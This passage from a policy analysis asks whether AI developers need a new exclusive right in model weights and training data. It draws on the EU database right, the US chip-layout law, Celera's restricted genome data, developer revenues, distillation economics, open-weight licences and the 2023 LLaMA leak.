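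The effect on public research would depend heavily on the exceptions. The 2019 exceptions cover the database right because the directive names it, so a new right would need its own exception. Even then, an exception modelled on Article 3 would let a university copy a protected corpus for its experiments but not publish the copy. Other groups would find it hard to check the results unless they could get the same data from the owner. A company using the same material would have to respect any reservation of rights, which would complicate joint projects between universities and industry.

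Open datasets could become harder to use through neglect, even if nobody wanted to restrict them. If a new right arose automatically, it could attach to datasets whose makers had always meant to share them but whose licences didn't mention it. Many open projects use Creative Commons licences, and version 4.0 of these, which covers the database right alongside copyright, came out in 2013, 17 years after the Directive. By the time licences are updated, maintainers may have moved on, and a dataset with hundreds of contributors may have no obvious owner who could waive the right. Regular updates to a dataset could also keep renewing the protection, as critics say they do under the present right.

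COMMUNIA wants the EU to abolish the database right, but suggests compulsory registration, broader mandatory exceptions and a maximum term if abolition proves impossible. Of these, registration would help open datasets most, because people who want to give their data away have no reason to register it, so their datasets would stay free of the right without a waiver.

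## What happened with special rights in chips and gene sequences?

Two American cases are more useful than the evidence on databases, which is too coarse to show how an exclusive right affects people who want to build on the protected material. In 1984 Congress created a special right in chip layouts, which, like weight files, are functional objects that a rival can copy whole. From 2001 to 2003, the company Celera restricted the use of its data on human genes. Scientists needed that data for their own research, much as they now need open weights and training corpora.

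### A right in chip layouts

Manufacturers build a chip in layers, using patterned masks like stencils to form the circuitry in each layer. Kasch, in *The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*, collects estimates from around 1983 that designing a leading chip cost $40 million to $50 million and that a rival could copy one in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000. The copying estimate came from executives at Intel, which led the campaign for protection, and at another chipmaker, Intersil.

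Existing law fit chip layouts about as badly as it fits model weights. Copyright excluded layouts because they are useful articles, and few were inventive enough to patent. In 1977 the US Copyright Office refused to register several Intel chips. Intel sued, but dropped the case when a bill to extend copyright to chip designs reached Congress. The industry was split at a 1979 hearing, with some companies fearing that the bill would outlaw reverse engineering, the standard practice of taking a competitor's chip apart to learn from it. The copyright approach eventually failed, partly, according to the National Academies Press, because its drafters wanted to put so many limits on it. Congress created a separate right instead.

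The U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products* sets out a law that lets the owner of an original chip layout stop others from copying it and from importing or selling chips that contain it. Protection begins when the owner registers the layout or first sells the chip, whichever comes first, and lasts ten years, extended to the end of the final calendar year. An owner who doesn't apply to register within two years of the first sale loses protection.

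The most unusual provision is the exception for reverse engineering, which Raskind, in *Reverse Engineering, Unfair Competition, and Fair Use*, considers an innovation in intellectual property law. A competitor may copy a layout to study it and then use what it learns in its own original layout. Congress expected honest reverse engineers to have a "paper trail" of their work. On Kasch's reading, a competitor with a convincing paper trail infringes only if its layout is "substantially identical" to the owner's, while a competitor without one infringes if the layouts are merely "substantially similar".

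The Act also excuses people who buy copied chips in good faith. They owe nothing for those they resell before learning of the owner's right, and only a reasonable royalty on those they resell afterward. Ben, with his reposted model, would need a broader rule, because the Act excuses importing and selling but not reproducing, and downloading a file reproduces it.

### Two verdicts

Brooktree, a San Diego chipmaker, sued the much larger Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in 1988. Brooktree's lawyer knew of no earlier case under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brooktree Sues Industry Giant Over Proprietary Chip Design*. The chips converted digital graphics into signals for colour displays, and one small memory cell, repeated more than six thousand times, filled about 80% of their area. AMD produced records of over fifteen months of work, which had cost it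 at least as much as Brooktree had spent. Brooktree replied that the records proved only that AMD was incompetent.

A judge refused to halt AMD's sales before trial, but a jury later awarded Brooktree $26 million. AMD argued on appeal that at least 20% of the chip was not copied. The appeal court upheld the verdict in 1992, holding that copying the central cell could be enough and that a paper trail doesn't prove originality. A company that spent $2 million fine-tuning someone else's model would also have a thorough paper trail, so a statute on weights would need a test that doesn't depend on effort alone.

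In the other major case, Altera accused Clear Logic of copying how it grouped transistors on its chips. Mondaq's *Rare Decision on Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* reports that a jury rejected Clear Logic's reverse-engineering defence, awarded about $36 million and barred further infringement. The appeal court upheld the result in 2005. Neither award shows what the chip right was worth on its own, because Altera also won on state-law claims and, as Judge Pauline Newman set out in the *Brooktree* appeal, AMD had infringed patents as well as layouts.

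Hsieh (2018), in *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law*, found no further litigation between 2005 and 2018. Hsieh calls *Altera* the only case litigated under the Act after *Brooktree*, though a footnote also lists a 1995 suit between Anadigics and Raytheon. The industry had called the law urgent, but it produced only a handful of cases in more than thirty years.

### Deterrence or technical change?

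Kasch accepts that the Act may have deterred some companies from copying, but doubts that deterrence explains so few cases. Even an effective law usually leaves borderline disputes, and the line between reverse engineering and copying is vague enough that there should have been plenty. Some disputes presumably ended in settlements, which leave no published decision. Companies may also have preferred patents to an untested law that many lawyers considered too narrow to be useful.

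Kasch's explanation is that copying had become impractical. In the early 1970s a pirate could photograph a chip layer by layer, trace the patterns and make a working copy. As circuits became smaller and denser, this worked only if the pirate had nearly the same equipment and manufacturing process as the original maker. By the early 1990s production could involve more than 450 processing steps and 45 cleaning steps. Even a pirate who wanted to do as little work as possible had to adapt the layout to a different factory, test it by simulation and learn to manufacture it without too many defects.

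The examples shown to Congress in 1979 support this account. One, a Soviet version of an Intel memory chip from 1974, does look like a direct copy. Kasch measured photographs of the other, a Toshiba chip, and found that its memory area was shorter than Intel's in one direction but not the other, so Toshiba hadn't simply shrunk the design. Its transistors also ran in columns instead of rows, and Toshiba used a more advanced process. Kasch concludes that it was probably legitimate reverse engineering.

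Technical change seems the better explanation, though nobody counted copied chips before and after 1984. In 1979, five years before the Act could have deterred anyone, some witnesses described the obstacles to copying. Kasch also predicted that standardised manufacturing and better design software might make copying easy again, but court cases show little sign that this happened.

If this explanation is right, the Act's disuse is a poor guide to how often developers would use a right in weights. Someone who copied a chip layout needed a suitable factory to use it, but a copied weight file works as well on rented computers as on the developer's. Copying weights is as easy as the industry said copying chips was in 1979, and nothing comparable to shrinking circuits has made it harder.

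Enforcement could be harder for model weights, however. A chip pirate sells a physical product, which the owner can buy and examine under a microscope, and the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act lets customs officers seize infringing imports. A company that offers a stolen model through an API doesn't hand over the weights, so the owner can't inspect them directly.

These few lawsuits also don't settle the main economic question, which is whether companies designed more chips because of the Chip Act. Hsieh puts worldwide chip sales at $213 billion in 2004 and $341 billion in 2016. The industry grew while hardly anyone sued under the Act, but one would expect that whether the right was unnecessary or an excellent deterrent.

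### How the chip right spread abroad

The Act was much more successful at getting other countries to protect chip layouts. A foreign company could get protection if it first sold its chip in the United States or if its country had joined a treaty on chip layouts with the United States. Otherwise, the president had to proclaim that its country protected American layouts either as well as it protected its own or on substantially the same terms as the Act.

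Congress also gave foreign governments an incentive to pass their own laws quickly. The commerce secretary could grant temporary protection to companies from a country that was making good-faith progress towards such a law, provided that the companies weren't pirating chips. A government that stalled risked leaving its chipmakers unprotected in the American market. The secretary's power was due to expire after three years, but Congress extended it to 1991 and then to 1995.

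Japan passed a chip-layout law in 1985, and the European Community adopted a directive in December 1986. The speed suggests that American pressure mattered, though both had chipmakers that might have wanted such a law anyway. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, made protecting chip layouts a general obligation from 1995. A presidential proclamation extended the American right to all present and future members of the organisation from 1996. The organisation had 146 members by April 2003.

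Much of the world therefore adopted the right when American courts had barely applied it and nobody had shown that it led to more chips. A right in weights could spread the same way, which would make an expiry date in the first statute less useful. Congress could let an American right lapse after ten years if the evidence for it was poor, but that would be harder if a trade agreement had by then required every member to have one.

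Reciprocity rules don't always get other countries to pass the same right. The EU database right has one, but the United States never passed an equivalent right. The pressure to do so seems to depend on how much foreign companies would lose and whether they want the right at home too.

### Celera's two years of control

The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and placed every gene it sequenced in the public domain. Celera, a private company, started its own sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft of the genome. By 2003, the public project had sequenced all the genes in Celera's draft. Celera controlled access to a gene's sequence until the public project sequenced it too.

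Celera used contracts to control how people used its genome data. Anyone could view the data online or order it on a free DVD after promising not to redistribute or commercialise it. Academics could use the data in non-commercial research and publish their results. Companies had to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. It was public knowledge that the genes would be free within two years, but Venter said that customers "didn't want to wait".

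*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) used this episode to measure how restrictions affect later work. It compares 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001. For each gene, Williams counted scientific papers on how it relates to diseases and other traits, checked whether researchers had found such a link, and recorded whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it by 2009.

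| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes sequenced in 2001 | Estimated reduction after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12–15% |
| Any known link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 28–35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

The raw gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. The last column therefore adjusts for how many papers scientists had published on each gene before 2001 and, at one end of each range, for the gene's position in the genome. It shows the reduction as a share of the average for all 27,882 genes in the data. Williams summarises the effect as 20% to 30%, which fits the table as a whole but is somewhat high for the number of papers.

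Adjusting for past papers can't remove every difference between genes, so Williams also compared each gene with itself over time:

$$y_{gt} = \alpha + \delta_g + \gamma_t + \beta C_{gt} + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

Here *y* is the outcome for gene *g* in year *t*, and *C* equals 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 otherwise. The term *δ* accounts for permanent differences between genes, such as medical importance, and *γ* accounts for anything that affects all genes in a given year, such as research funding. *β* is then the effect of Celera's control. Williams estimates that this control reduced the number of papers per gene by 0.11 a year, or 45% of the average, and lowered the chance of a known link to a trait by 8.3 percentage points, or 22% of the average.

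A third test uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier papers on a gene don't predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year. But several years later, scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003, which suggests that the extra year of restrictions prevented about a year's worth of research that later work didn't make up for.

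### Why didn't licences solve the problem?

In theory Celera should have sold a licence to anyone with a profitable idea, but Williams suggests several reasons why it often didn't. Celera didn't know how much a product would cost to develop, so it could easily ask for too much. Licensees usually negotiated after paying for the research, which left them with little bargaining power. To get a licence, they also had to describe their idea to Celera, which was developing genetic products itself and might copy it.

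Academics had formal permission to use the data, but some weren't sure what that permission covered. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

The study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003, so competition may have brought all the later research forward. Some scientists may have studied other genes instead, in which case the total loss of research was smaller than the loss on Celera's genes. When a gene entered the public domain, it also appeared in the public database that researchers used as a standard reference, so some of the increase in research might come from better or more convenient data rather than from the end of Celera's terms.

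### Why gene patents had no visible effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. They linked the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later work on the same genes. Simply comparing patented with unpatented genes would mislead, because patented genes looked more valuable even before they were patented.

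To deal with this, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so whether a gene gets a patent is partly luck.

The two studies can both be right, because Celera and the patent owners restricted different things. A patent application makes the sequence public, so scientists can read it without signing anything, and may well ignore the patent unless they expect their work to lead to a product soon. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they saw the data. Williams also cites surveys of biomedical researchers which suggest that restricted access to data, software and other inputs affects which projects scientists choose.

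The studies also used different comparison groups. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes in the public domain. Sampat and Williams compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in rejected ones, which had also spent time under the threat of a patent. If that uncertainty discouraged researchers, it would have affected both groups, and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

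### From genes to models

Celera's terms closely resemble an open-weight licence that allows research but requires companies to negotiate before commercial use. The Celera study is therefore as much a warning about restrictive licences, which developers can already write, as about a new property right. A new right would cause no comparable loss if the developer chose a permissive licence.

The 20% to 30% figure shouldn't be applied directly to models. A scientist who wants to study Huntington's disease can't choose a different gene, but a company that dislikes one model's licence can often fine-tune another model, and most of the leading models on Hugging Face have permissive licences. The restriction would do more harm where there is no substitute, for example when safety researchers want to know how a particular frontier model behaves.

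A temporary restriction could, however, do more harm to research on a model than on a gene. Genes were just as worth studying when Celera's control ended after two years. A two-year restriction on a model could last for most of the time that anyone wants to build on it, and releasing the weights afterward would do little to make up for the lost work.

The Celera evidence applies most directly to unusual training corpora, such as a large collection of medical conversations, which developers can't easily replace and must copy to use. Corpora made from public web pages are easier to replace.

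A right in weights or corpora could perhaps work more like a gene patent. Since it would bind everyone, the owner would no longer need to make each user accept a contract before downloading a published file, and researchers could examine the file without signing anything. But studying a model requires a copy of its weights, whereas a scientist can read a patented sequence without infringing the patent. The statute would need to explicitly allow researchers to make that copy and share it with their students.

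## Do AI developers need a new right to justify their investment?

Past special rights in databases and chip designs don't show that such rights increase production. A right in model weights could still have a different effect, because weights cost far more to make than a trade directory and are much easier to copy than a modern chip. If copying is deterring investment, developers should be struggling to pay for training, but the largest closed developers can raise huge sums without a new right. Firms that publish weights or sell specialised models and datasets have a better case for one.

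### The incentive argument

According to *Position* (2025), the economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because ideas are easy to copy.

Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and then earns $50 million a month above the cost of running it. The developer needs ten months to recover its money. After three months, a rival gets a copy. The rival has no development costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of running the model, and the developer has to match that price. The developer has recovered $150 million of its investment and loses the other $350 million. Investors who foresee this won't fund the model, so it won't be built.

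The investment argument for a new right depends on how soon copies appear. If the first copy appears after a year, the developer has already made a profit. Neither version of the proposed right would protect the investment if a rival independently trained an equally good model within three months.

Even where the argument holds, governments could pay for development through grants or prizes instead of creating an exclusive right. *Position* uses Arrow's point to support nearly the opposite policy, which would require frontier laboratories to release a small open model alongside each large one so that knowledge spreads.

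### How developers recover their costs now

A closed developer keeps its model's weights secret and sells only hosted access, so its customers have no weights to pass on. This delays the first copy, perhaps for the model's whole commercial life, and gives the developer a head start in selling each new model while competitors work out how to match it.

The need for computing capacity protects a developer even if its model weights leak. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of its share-offering prospectus. A company with stolen weights would avoid the cost of developing the model but would still need data centres to serve customers on that scale. Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it can't cancel. A large cloud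 company already has the capacity, but it would be easy to sue if it used stolen weights.

Customer relationships also help developers recover their investment. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Many of them presumably also want support, security guarantees and the next model, which a copy of the weights doesn't provide. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds that better models attract more use, which generates private data that the developer can use to improve them further.

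### Investment without a property right

Anthropic raised $81.31 billion in November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, even though copyright probably does not protect its most valuable files. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports the sum, which its headline gives in Singapore dollars. The shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

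Anthropic was also covering much of its spending from sales. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its adjusted operating profit for the period was $1.62 billion, which excludes some real costs, such as paying employees in shares. Its official result was a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

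OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but remained "far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. A right against copying would not change OpenAI's heavy spending on growth or its competition with Anthropic and Google, which train their own models. Anthropic faced the same risk of copying in that quarter and reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

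These figures show that capital is available to leading developers under present law, but not that the amount is ideal. Investors may be paying too much, and ABC News mentions fears of an AI bubble. Developers could also be investing more than is good for society. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* argues that a model's profitability depends on its advantage over rivals, so firms must keep investing just to hold their position. Spending that mainly moves customers from one developer to another is worth more to the company that does it than to everyone else.

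They also do not show that the money goes to the most useful projects. A developer can sell a better coding assistant more easily than a method for testing whether a model is safe, and a property right in model weights would do little to change that.

They also come from a period in which the leading closed developers have mostly kept their weights secret. If thieves began posting each new frontier model within weeks of its launch, investors might reconsider. Anthropic's share sale doesn't show how they would respond.

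### Which developers have the best case?

Closed frontier developers have the weakest case for a new right, because they can keep their model weights secret and charge for access. A right that only prohibits copying might be valuable to them after a theft, but it affects investment only if fear of theft is deterring investors now, and there is little sign of that in Anthropic's finances.

Firms that publish weights give up secrecy, and any company with enough hardware can then sell access to their models. Suppose it costs 60 cents to produce a million tokens of output, and the publisher charges a dollar. At a margin of 40 cents, it must sell 50 trillion tokens to recover $20 million in training costs. If another host offers the same model for 65 cents and the publisher matches that price, it must sell 400 trillion. A right that bound every host could let the publisher collect fees even from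 those that never accepted its licence.

Companies that publish their model weights have other ways to earn money. A company that sells chips or cloud computing can gain when more people run models, even if it earns nothing from the weights. Moonshot also keeps access exclusive for a short period. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights 11 days later (ignacyr, 2026, *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*). Sales in that period are unlikely to pay for a model of that size, so Moonshot must expect to benefit in other ways, such as from reputation, later sales or investors' support. Firms like Moonshot invest without a special right, but others that depend on licence fees may never start.

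Makers of specialised models and datasets probably have the best case for a new right. A hospital might refuse to send patient records to an outside service, and a company selling it a model for reading scans would then have to hand over the model file. The company may have only a few dozen possible customers, and one leaked copy could reach most of them. Sellers of training data usually have to deliver the data itself, and their contracts with buyers won't bind anyone who later receives a copy.

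Some of these makers already have protection in the EU, where the database right covers many collected corpora. Protection is weaker for data that a company creates and for sellers in the United States. A new right could plausibly make some of these projects worth funding, although evidence of how many fail for lack of protection is hard to find. It would also do more social harm here, because later research suffers most from restrictions on the data that is hardest to replace.

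### How long does a model keep its value?

Frontier models seem to lose most of their commercial value long before the end of a 15-year term like the database right's, though total company revenue is only indirect evidence of this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the same quarter as demand for its newer models picked up. Customers appear to respond to new models within months. Open-weight models, which are not far behind, add to the competition.

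A simple calculation shows what a long term adds. If a model's revenue halves every *h* years, the share of its lifetime revenue that falls within the first *T* years is

$$1 - 2^{-T/h}$$

The table gives this share for three rates of decline. The rates are assumptions, since nobody outside the companies can see how much each model earns.

| Revenue halves every | First 3 years | First 5 years | First 15 years |
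|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 98% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 year | 88% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 82% | 99% |

For a frontier model, the first two rows look more realistic than the third. In those two rows, a three-year term would cover at least 88% of the revenue, and the next 12 years would add at most about 12%. Investors deciding whether to fund the model would value that addition even less, because they prefer early returns. But throughout those 12 years, researchers and small companies would need permission to adapt the old model.

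Specialised models and corpora may keep their value for longer than frontier models. For example, a developer can use a good collection of medical conversations to train several generations of models. A single term of protection for all weights and corpora would therefore be either too long for frontier models or too short for some datasets. Legislators would do better to set separate terms, or to offer short terms that owners could renew for a fee.

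### Has distillation changed the calculation?

Some policy analysts argue that distillation makes secrecy inadequate. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, warns that distillation could "weaken the commercial incentives underpinning frontier AI investment". It cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. Jensen, in *Protecting Our Edge*, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation undermines the economics of AI innovation and asked Congress to expand intellectual property protection.

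Jensen's main example compares OpenAI with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that OpenAI accuses of distilling its models. DeepSeek's R1 model cost as little as $6 million to train, while ChatGPT 5 reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the $6 million covers only the computing used to train R1. DeepSeek probably spent much more when experiments are included.

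Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, offer a more careful version of the economic argument. In their mathematical model, a developer sells access to a strong model at a fixed price. A competitor buys some of its outputs, trains a weaker model on them and chooses a lower price. Customers differ in how much they care about quality. The developer's revenue is

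$$U_1 = M v_1 p_1 + n p_1$$

where *M* is the size of the market, *v*₁ the developer's share of it, *p*₁ its price and *n* the number of tokens the competitor buys for training. Distillation can reduce *v*₁ by much more than the extra sales in the second term make up for.

In one of their examples, the competitor's model is half as good and costs a quarter as much. The developer serves 40% of potential customers before the competitor arrives and 10% afterwards, so it loses three quarters of its ordinary sales revenue. But the competitor serves 60%, so the share of potential customers who have a model rises from 40% to 70%.

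Sen and colleagues find that a large enough penalty can stop distillation if someone can detect it reliably, but that users then lose the benefits of competition. The developer can also sell a smaller model of its own. In the same example, if this model matches the competitor's quality at a slightly lower price, the developer takes all the competitor's customers and recovers more than half of its original revenue, even after paying to release the smaller model.

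Developers already sell distilled versions of their own models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Anthropic describing this practice as routine among frontier laboratories. Developers probably do this mainly to serve customers who want a cheaper model, but it also leaves less of the market for a competitor's distilled copy.

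The theory can't settle the investment question, because it assumes the developer's first model already exists. Its revenue equation leaves out the cost of creating that model, and the theory doesn't include the developer's decision about whether to build another. A developer that lost three quarters of its revenue might cancel its next model, or spend more on it to get ahead again.

Events so far give little reason to think that distillation has made frontier investment unprofitable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence of large distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and its record share sale followed in November. Revenue might have grown faster without distillation, but investors who knew about the problem still invested.

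Researchers also disagree about how much distillation helps. The IAPS memo concedes that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve a weaker one, and that distillation may not help with important methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

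If distillation turns out to reduce investment, a right that covers only copying wouldn't help, but lawmakers could act without creating a property right. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado accepts that foreign competitors benefit from American research without making comparable investments, but wants Congress to target fraudulent accounts and systematic extraction.

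### What would underinvestment look like?

Low profits alone wouldn't show that developers need a new right, because developers also lose money when they overspend or when an independent rival builds something better. Stronger evidence would isolate the effect of copying. If a developer cut the budget for its next model after the current one was leaked or heavily distilled, while similar developers kept spending, copying would be the likely reason. Records of investors turning down specialised models because buyers could pass on the file would also help, especially if the same investors funded comparable models that the seller could host.

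Researchers could also test whether the EU database right encourages investment by comparing European and American companies. If it does, European companies should favour collected data, which the right often covers, over created data more strongly than American companies do. The comparison would need to use similar kinds of data, such as medical images and recorded speech, because synthetic text has become cheaper everywhere for reasons unrelated to the law.

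## Would a right lead to more or less open release?

A special right in model weights would probably lead some developers to publish models they now sell privately, though with conditions attached. It would also make published models harder to combine and build on. It would change little at the frontier, where developers keep their best models closed for reasons that a right against copying doesn't address.

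Publishing a model's weights ends their trade-secret protection, so a developer that wants to prevent resale has a reason to keep the model closed. With an exclusive right, it could publish the weights for anyone to study and still sue a company that sold copies, even if that company had never accepted its licence.

A property right could also reduce openness. Owners might start charging for models they now give away, and people who combine several models would need more permissions. The terms of release therefore matter as much as the number of releases. Suppose that, because of the right, ten developers publish previously closed models for non-commercial use, and ten others replace a permissive licence with one that requires companies to pay. The public could then download ten more models, but companies could use ten fewer for free.

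### How current licences work

A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, lets people use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the licence text and notices. Use-restricted licences also let people change and share the model but ban particular uses. Henderson and Lemley cite OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbids using a model to provide medical advice, among other things. Use-restricted licences usually require anyone who shares the model to pass on the restrictions.

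Some large developers write their own terms. People accept Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who builds a new model on it must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires a notice in every copy and compliance with a separate list of banned uses. Small developers pay nothing, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, including a few of Meta's largest competitors, need a separate licence.

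*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.6 million models and breaks down the licences of about 605,000. It classes 62.8% as permissive and 19.0% as licences written specially for machine learning, which often restrict use. Only about 3% had a standard non-commercial licence. This may be because developers who want to prevent resale don't trust licences and keep their models closed, or because most publishers don't mind resale, and the counts are consistent with both.

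### Why conditions may fail without a property right

In the Llama 3.1 licence, Meta grants permission under its "intellectual property or other rights" in the model. If Meta has no such rights in the weights, as seems likely, people who get the file from someone else don't need its permission. Meta could argue that they accepted the licence by using the model, but a court might not hold someone to terms they never saw.

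Open-source software licences have a firmer legal basis, because copyright makes it unlawful to copy a program without permission and the licence gives that permission. If Ben copied a program and claimed that he had never accepted its licence, he would be admitting that he had no right to copy it. This is how "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute altered versions to share their source code on the same terms, can bind people the programmer has never dealt with. In *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), a US appeal court held that the terms of an open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions, so the programmer could sue for infringement as well as breach of contract.

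A right in weights could give open-weight licences similar force, but only for some of their conditions. Henderson and Lemley explain that a copyright suit can enforce only limits tied to the rights copyright grants. In *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), the court treated the ban on automatic game-playing programs in World of Warcraft as a contractual promise, because a player who broke it did not infringe the copyright in the game.

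By analogy, the owner of a right that covers only copying could sue a company that sold copies of a model without permission. A licence term that bans using the model for medical advice would probably remain a contractual promise, binding only those who accepted it, because it concerns what people do with a copy they already have. Drafters could avoid this limit by making it an infringement to run a model without permission, but owners would then control every use of a published model.

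Publishers of open data in the EU have to license or waive the database right as well as copyright. Wikidata and Europeana waived it, but OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, licenses it. Since 2012 its licence has used copyright, the database right and contract to require anyone who publishes an improved version of its database to share that version on the same terms. A special right can therefore support openness, although OpenStreetMap has to rely on copyright and contract in countries without a database right.

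Existing open-weight licences would not mention a new right. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants permission under copyright and patents. Courts would probably infer permission under the new right too, but legislators could avoid the question by protecting only models released after the law took effect.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to enforce ownership of model weights in 2023. On 24 February it offered its LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Users soon also put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face.

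On 20 March 2023, a contractor acting for Meta complained to GitHub about a repository called llama-dl. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) described Meta as the "copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights", but did not explain how anyone could have copyright in the weights. The contractor alleged that most or all of the repository's copies on GitHub infringed too, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

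American platforms usually act quickly on takedown notices because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects them from liability if they do. A user can contest a notice, and the platform can then restore the material unless the claimant goes to court. Meta would have had to defend its copyright in court, but it gave up.

No court ruled on whether Meta's claim was valid, but even a doubtful claim was enough to remove hundreds of repositories from a platform, at least for a while. With a clear statutory right, Meta could have won the contested cases and perhaps kept LLaMA off the main sites, but people would have continued to share the file over BitTorrent. The United States would also need a new takedown procedure, because the DMCA's applies only to copyright.

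After the leak, Meta released Llama 2 more widely than its earlier model. The July 2023 licence allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially, even though people had just ignored Meta's earlier licence on a large scale. Other developers might behave differently, but Meta's decision is evidence against the idea that developers need an enforceable right before they will publish.

Meta has also sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small open-source language-model project. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project removed its versions of Llama from the repositories it controls and set up a mirror site in Germany. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the exact legal claims are not fully public.

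Heretic complied without a court ruling, probably because volunteers who work in public are easy to find and can rarely afford a lawsuit. A statutory right would make such notices harder to resist. That would help a developer whose model somebody was reselling, but also give owners more power over projects that do them no commercial harm.

### Licences that people ignore

Many people who build on open models appear to break the licence terms. Jewitt and colleagues examined about 362,000 links between models and software projects on GitHub, and found that the project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of them. About 85% of these conflicts arose when a project with a permissive licence used a model with a special machine-learning licence.

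The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the method. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules of an EU licensing tool to the same links, they found conflicts in only 3.2%, because those rules largely omit the terms of AI licences. Their own method covers these terms but may overstate the number of breaches. They looked for code that runs a particular model, but such code can download the weights from the developer's official page. In that case, the project may not distribute the model, so it may not have to pass on the model's terms.

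Licences also change when people fine-tune models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counts 162 types of licence on Hugging Face and finds that they drift from commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones as people build new models from existing ones. But people can't grant more permission than they received. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who shares an altered version to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. If Ana fine-tuned a restricted model and labelled the result Apache 2.0, Ben could infringe a new property right by relying on her label.

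Large organisations are careless about licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 items with permissive labels from 15 major organisations on Hugging Face. Only seven came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 had both.

These companies presumably meant to give permission, so the missing text causes little trouble now. It would matter more if users needed permission to copy the weights. A court would probably accept the label as evidence of permission, but a cautious company might avoid the model or pay a lawyer to check.

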